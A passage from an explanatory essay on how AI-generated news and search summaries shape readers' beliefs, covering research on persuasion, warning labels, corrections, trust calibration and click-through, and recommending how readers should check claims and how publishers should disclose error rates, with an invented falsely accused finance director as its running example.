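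The two sets of results may be compatible. Karell and colleagues gave everyone a finished text, whereas people searching the web had to choose pages and combine what they found. That effort may have helped them learn. Reading an AI summary could therefore be better than reading another short text but worse than reading several sources.

Karell and colleagues tested recall of accurate facts, so they found a benefit to weigh against the harm from errors. Someone who reads a correct summary of a fraud inquiry may understand Ruth Amble's role as a witness better than someone who gives up halfway through a long article. But if clear writing helps readers remember facts, it may also help them remember a false accusation.

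### How search summaries shift opinions

A search summary can change people's opinions without adding any information. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults an imitation page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four that were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary of those results, written by an AI model that the researchers had instructed to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

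Seeing a summary moved people's attitudes about 0.4 points on a six-point scale towards the position it presented, compared with seeing no summary. This effect is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but notable for such a short text, especially as the results below it included the opposite case. Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either.

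Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle had a much smaller effect. It made a clear difference only to attitudes, and only for summaries about harms. Moving search summaries further down the page would therefore do little to reduce their effect.

A summary of a topic's benefits more easily persuaded people who knew little about the topic than people who knew more. Familiarity gave no comparable protection against a summary of harms. If the same is true of claims about people, knowing something about Amble might not protect a reader from believing a false accusation against her.

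The summaries drew only on the search results beneath them, so a critic would probably accept them as faithful. The experiment was limited, however, because participants could not click on the results and answered questions straight after reading. The health topics were also matters of debate, while a claim that detectives arrested someone is either true or false, and a reader can look it up.

Summaries also affect other kinds of judgement. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a University of California, San Diego study in which people were more willing to buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews than after reading human-written text. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries made polarised social media discussions look balanced. A summary of a dispute between an accuser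 and the accused might likewise mislead readers about how much support each side has.

### From road signs to reputations

None of these experiments gave people a false summary of a news report and then measured what they thought of the person it named, so the results could overstate or understate the harm.

People who watched the crash had a memory of the real sign to compare with the false summary. For most people who read that detectives arrested Ruth Amble, the summary would be the first they had heard of the case, so they would have no memory to contradict it. In this respect, the crash experiment may underestimate how easily a news reader accepts an error.

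On the other hand, people who read the news may also see other reports. Darts fans who saw the alert about Luke Littler could soon have found out that he had not yet played the final. A hospital's finance director gets much less coverage, so a false claim about her might go unchallenged for longer.

An accusation is also more striking than a road sign, so readers might remember it better or be more inclined to check it. The finding about people who identified with the police suggests that loyalties matter too. Someone who already distrusts a politician may be quicker to accept a false report of that politician's arrest, but an experiment with news summaries would have to confirm this.

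### Labels, warnings and corrections

General labels seem to do little to reduce the influence of false text. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labelling political messages as written by AI or by a human expert had no effect on how persuasive they were, even though most participants believed the labels. The Debrief reports on another experiment, with over 400 people, in which an AI label on science posts sometimes made misinformation more credible and correct information less so.

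Warnings that AI can be wrong have a similar weakness. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, gave participants a misleading AI-generated article. Some first received a message designed to lower their trust in AI. The message lowered their general trust but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A simple disclaimer that AI-generated information may be misleading had no effect. Apple's red warning about its news summaries is a disclaimer of this kind.

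Debunking worked better than a general warning. In the second of two experiments (1,223 participants in total), Spearing, Gile and colleagues reduced the article's influence by addressing its false content after people had read it. Unlike a general warning, a correction can tell readers which statements are wrong.

Even after a specific correction, people may keep relying on a claim that they know to be false. Psychologists call this "continued influence". A manager might accept that detectives never arrested Amble, for instance, and still feel uneasy about hiring her. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) reports a similar effect with deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos made with AI. The videos influenced even participants who believed a warning and knew that the video was fake. The researchers could not rule out that the way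 they framed the task contributed to this result. A warning about a video also differs from a correction to a news summary, so the effect may not be the same size for summaries.

For a person falsely accused, the number of readers a correction reaches may matter more than how well it persuades them. Suppose 1,000 people believe a false alert about Amble's arrest, and 300 of them later see a correction. If the correction persuades 80% of those 300, 760 people still believe the alert. Even if it persuaded all 300, 700 would still believe it. An operator that records which summaries it showed to whom could send the correction to everyone who saw the false alert.

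A correction should deny the false claim and say what happened. For example, "Detectives did not arrest Ruth Amble; they interviewed her as a witness" gives readers the correct version to remember, unlike a note about an unspecified "inaccuracy".

In the 1978 experiments, later information had more influence when it came just before people had to rely on their memory. If the same is true of corrections, one might help Amble most shortly before an employer makes a decision about her. But she would rarely know when an employer was deciding, or who had seen the alert.

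## How much to trust a corrected summary

Ofcom's *News Report 2026* (2026) found that about one in five British adults had used AI tools for news in the month before the survey. Among people aged 25 to 34, the share was 37%, according to *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026). Yet the public rated AI services as less trustworthy and less accurate than any other way of getting news except social media and video-sharing sites. How far a reader should trust a corrected summary depends on what the check covered, what the summary claims and how the reader plans to use it.

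### What readers trust and where they click

Many people come across AI summaries without looking for them. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveyed people in nine countries in 2026. In the previous week, 57% of respondents had seen AI-generated answers in a search engine and 20% had seen a bulleted AI news summary (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*).

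Most people who used AI for news (72%) trusted the answers. In a separate survey for the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. The 44% includes chatbot users who never ask about the news, which probably explains much of the difference between the two surveys. In Britain, only 6% of the public trust chatbots' answers, the lowest share in any country surveyed, according to the *2026 Digital News Report* from NUNS, a Serbian journalists' association.

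Simon reports that 64% chose speed and ease as a main reason for using AI, while only 21% thought it more reliable than other sources. Someone who uses a summary to save time is unlikely to check it.

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed a search summary, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. They stopped browsing after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one.

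These differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues allowed for the wording of the search and each person's habits. The study still can't show that the summaries caused the differences, because Google may show summaries for questions that need less further reading. The 1% may also be a little low, because the researchers collected the pages in April, after the browsing, and looked at no more than three cited links per summary.

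People describe their own habits very differently. In a study for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers, the pollster Ipsos asked a British sample about clicking on links to news media. For a Google search summary, 34% said they would click on at least one link, compared with 26% for ChatGPT (Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). The surveys cover different countries and years, and the 34% is a share of people while the 1% is a share of visits. The gap still suggests that many readers mean to check more often than they do.

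The AOP has an interest in showing that AI reduces its members' visitor numbers, but that interest would favour low click figures, so it cannot explain why the self-reports are so high. Technology companies also have interests here. Google helps fund the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report, according to the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (2026).

Nearly half of the people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source, according to Reuters Institute figures from 27 markets. They make up 4% of all respondents, because only 9% use chatbots for news at all. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts that 4% beside the 44% of users who trust chatbots, as if both were shares of the same group. The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds responsible.

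Some readers check the news with the same kind of tool that wrote the summary. A third of those who use chatbots for news have asked one whether a news source is reliable. That may help with an obscure website, but different models often make the same mistakes, so a chatbot's assessment is weaker evidence than the original article.

### Calibrated trust

A reader's trust in a service is calibrated when their confidence in its summaries matches how often the summaries are right. If 97% of the summaries are right, a reader who is 97% confident in each one is calibrated. A reader who treats them all as certain over-trusts the service, and one who expects a third of them to be wrong under-trusts it.

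Trusting a summary too much or too little can hurt the person it describes. An employer may turn down Ruth Amble, the finance director in the invented hospital story, because of an arrest that never happened. Another may dismiss an accurate summary that describes her as a witness, and go on believing a rumour.

A service's error rate varies by subject, so it is not enough for a reader's confidence to match the service's average accuracy. A reader who is 97% confident in every summary may be slightly too suspicious of football results and far too sure of claims about a little-known local official.

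Surveys of trust don't measure whether readers are calibrated. Someone may tell a pollster that they trust a chatbot and still expect one answer in five to contain a serious mistake, which is close to the rate the EBU's journalists found in 2025. To measure calibration, researchers would have to ask readers how likely each summary in a set is to be right, then compare those estimates with how often the summaries were right.

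### What "checked" means for one summary

A check is a good reason to trust a summary more. In the worked example of a correction loop, 20% of drafts were faulty before correction and 2.8% of summaries were faulty afterwards, so the odds that a summary was right rose from 4:1 to about 35:1. But those odds describe the whole batch, and the faulty summaries carry the same "checked" label as the correct ones.

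In the worked example, about 3.1% of the summaries that the editor model had rewritten at least once were faulty, compared with 2.7% of those that passed the critic at the first attempt. The example therefore gives readers no reason to assume that a corrected summary is safer than one that needed no correction. The gap could be wider in practice, because drafts that fail a check tend to be about more difficult material.

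Correction can also make a text look more accurate than it is. A correction loop removes the clumsy contradictions and nonexistent names that readers rely on to spot errors. The errors that remain are mostly plausible, like the false win in the first rewrite of the football story.

The word "checked" is also vague. It might mean that a human editor called the hospital, or that a language model compared the draft with a headline. Many readers will take it to mean "true", but most automatic checks only test whether the summary agrees with its source.

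Labelling only some texts can also make readers trust the unlabelled ones more. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues attached warnings to some false headlines and left others unmarked. People judged the unmarked false headlines more accurate than they did when no headline carried a warning. If a publisher put "may contain errors" only on summaries its critic flagged as doubtful, readers might conclude that the rest were accurate, including those whose errors the critic had missed.

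### Warnings, stated confidence and highlighting

A general warning covers accurate and inaccurate text alike. Katherine Clayton and colleagues tested one in *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020) and found that it slightly reduced belief in false headlines but also reduced belief in true ones. The simple disclaimer that Spearing, Gile and colleagues tested had no effect. Apple's red warning is therefore unlikely to help readers tell a false alert from a true one.

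Expressing doubt about a specific answer seems more useful. In the 2024 paper *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an imaginary AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. *First Impressions* also cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which showing people a model's confidence score helped them adjust their trust.

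A confidence statement about a corrected summary helps only if the stated confidence is lower when the summary is wrong. When the critic passes a faulty summary, it has missed the fault, so a score based on its verdict will tend to be high for that summary. A score based on a different kind of check, such as whether several independent reports agree, would be more informative.

Highlighting doubtful phrases shows readers where to look, but it can also make them trust a summary less than they should. Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral tested highlighting that showed how confident the system was in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large randomised experiment with a representative American sample. It made people less willing to trust and share the system's answers, even where it indicated high confidence. The colouring alone seems to make people wary of everything. A better design might avoid this,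 and a reader who sees "arrested" marked as doubtful might well open the article.

### Links, logos and the order of reading

Links let readers check a claim, but they also make the claim more believable to people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Yifan Ding and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with no citations, one or five. Citations increased trust even when the researchers had picked them at random. People who opened the citations trusted the answers less. Li and Aral also found that links raised trust in AI search answers when the links were wrong or invented. Because the click rate is near 1%, the main effect of links on most readers may be to reassure them.

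Readers' trust in an AI answer also depends on the source it cites. In the AOP's survey of 1,000 British people, more than 90% trusted an answer that cited a source they trusted completely, but only about 25% did so when they had no view of the source, and about 10% when they completely distrusted it (Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*). The AOP presents this as proof of its members' value to AI companies, and it probably is, but this trust can mislead readers. Although the BBC's reputation is a good guide to its own articles, it is a poor guide to the accuracy of machine-written summaries of them, as the false alert about Luigi Mangione showed.

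Reading the source first may offer some protection. *First Impressions* describes an experiment in which 278 Americans read descriptions of four products (a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags) and rated each from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI summary of customer reviews and a selection of the reviews, in one order or the other, and rated the product again after each.

An AI summary moved people's attitudes about 0.9 points towards its verdict if they read it before the reviews, but only about 0.4 points if they read it afterwards. Negative summaries had the most influence, moving attitudes by about 1.5 points when read first and 0.6 when read second. Participants ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summaries and often underestimated how far the summaries had swayed them.

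The experiment used a dog leash, which has no reputation to damage, so the sizes of its effects won't carry over directly to news. Still, it suggests that a phone should show the publisher's headline above the summary, particularly when the story is an accusation. The experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues suggests that moving a search summary down the page achieves less, perhaps because people can still read it first.

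Readers who begin with the summary can still benefit from opening the source afterwards. When the reviews contradicted the summary, they could shift the opinion readers had already formed from it.

### When checking is worth the trouble

Nobody can check everything, and a reader who tried would lose the benefit of having summaries. A simple rule helps. Let p be the chance that the summary is wrong, L the cost if it is wrong and the reader relies on it, and c the cost of checking. Open the source when

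p × L > c

The table sets the cost of checking at 1. The middle column of results uses the 2.8% rate from the worked example. The others use 0.5%, roughly what the same loop would achieve with a modern summariser, and 20%, the rate for an old summariser before any correction. The costs are only examples, for readers to replace with their own.

| If this is wrong | Cost (L) | p = 0.5% | p = 2.8% | p = 20% |
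|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score of a match | 10 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 2 |
| The wording of a quotation | 50 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 10 |
| A report that somebody has died | 300 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 60 |
| A criminal accusation | 500 | 2.5 | 14 | 100 |

At an error rate of 2.8%, the accusation scores 14 and is well worth checking, while the match score comes to 0.28 and is not. The accusation would still be worth checking unless the error rate fell below 0.2%. Better summarisers therefore let readers skip more checks on trivial claims than on serious ones.

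The rule has several weaknesses. The 2.8% is the chance of a fault anywhere in the summary, so the accusation may be correct even when the summary is faulty. If only one faulty summary in ten had its fault in the accusation, the result would drop from 14 to 1.4, and a small change in the assumed costs could reverse the decision. On the other hand, the error rate is probably higher than average for little-known people and people who share a name with someone else. Checking against the source is also less valuable because it misses mistakes in the source itself.

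The reader has to do the check, but most of the harm from an error falls on somebody else. If only 20 of the 500 units fall on the reader, the reader's expected harm is 0.56, and a purely selfish reader wouldn't check. Amble would still stand to lose the other 480. This is a strong argument for publishers to check serious accusations themselves. Even if a thorough check by a human editor took 10 times as much effort as a reader's quick look, that would be less than the expected harm of 14, and one check would serve every reader.

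The harm an error causes also depends on what the reader does next. Someone who glances at an accusation and forgets it does little damage, unlike the organisers who cancelled Ashley MacIsaac's concert. Readers who can't check a claim can still avoid repeating it.

### Which claims to check, and how

Statements about crimes, deaths, health, money and quotations should be checked first. A single wrong word can make one of them false, and these mistakes are harmful and often hard to undo.

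| Claim | What to compare with the source |
|---|---|
| Crime | The exact step (questioned, arrested, charged, convicted), any denial, and the person's full name, age and home town |
| Death | Who died, who announced it, and whether a second outlet has confirmed it |
| Health | The date of the advice, the country it applies to, and the dose or age group |
| Money | The unit, the period, and whether a figure is a forecast, a claim or a result |
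| Quotation | The exact words, the speaker, and the occasion |

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which accompanies the EBU and BBC audit, classifies the faults in the audited answers and sets out what a good answer needs: accuracy, context, a clear line between opinion and fact, and sources that readers can check. Its intended readers include technology companies and journalists, but many of its examples can help anyone see what to look for in an answer.

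A reader who opens a cited link still has to check that the page contains the claim. ChatGPT cited a Wikipedia article that didn't exist, and Gemini supported a statement about Greenland with a link to another Gemini conversation. The quickest method is to search the page for the person's surname and read the sentences around it. For a quotation, the reader can search for three or four distinctive words. If they don't appear, the quotation may be invented, or it may be a paraphrase or translation put in quotation marks.

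Readers should also check the date of the source. Copilot relied on a BBC page from 2006 when it described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way in Oxford. When a summary gives a number, readers should check what total it is out of. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about one in nine. According to the source, only 29 of the events had enough data to judge, so the correct share was 25 out of 29.

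A source's failure to mention an event doesn't prove that the event didn't happen. Perplexity found nothing in a Georgian broadcaster's reports about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, and answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one. If the linked article doesn't mention Amble's arrest, the summary is unfaithful to that article, but an arrest could still have happened, so the claim is unconfirmed. The best way to check it is to find a second, independent report.

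Researchers have tested only some of this advice. The police-report experiment by Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues gives some support for actively looking for errors. *First Impressions* cites work on diabetes prediction in which guided reflection reduced people's over-reliance on AI and improved their decisions. The toolkit's checklists are relevant because they come from faults in real answers, but that isn't evidence that they help readers catch more errors. The decision rule and the order of claims in the table are judgements about consequences.

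### What publishers should disclose about their checks

A publisher that labels a summary "checked" should say who or what checked it and against what. "An editor read this against the article before publication" and "software compared this with the article" justify different amounts of trust. Operators of search summaries should also disclose whether the critic read the full pages or only extracts, and whether it checked for different people with the same name.

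The most useful number would be the residual error rate, measured by people checking a random sample of published summaries. A publisher could write, for example, "We checked 1,000 of last month's summaries by hand and found faults in 28." That result would put the true rate at roughly 2% to 4%. Smaller samples can make the system look more accurate than it is. If the true rate is 2.8%, an editor who checks only 100 summaries has about a 6% chance of finding no faults.

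Publishers should give separate error rates for accusations, quotations and stories about little-known people, rather than a single average, and should count harmful errors separately from minor ones such as misspelt place names. They should also say what happens to a draft that still fails after the last round of correction, since a system that releases it deserves less trust than one that withholds it.

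Such figures might change how readers behave. *First Impressions* cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which both the accuracy people were told a model had and the accuracy they observed affected their trust in its predictions about speed dating. News readers may not respond in the same way, and many may not read a page of error rates. But journalists, regulators and the people named in summaries would read it, and they could hold the publisher to the published rates.

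For a serious accusation, the summary could show the supporting sentence from the article beside it, so that readers can compare the two without opening a link. Editors should test this design with both true and false summaries before relying on it, because a quoted sentence could reassure readers as Ding's random citations did.
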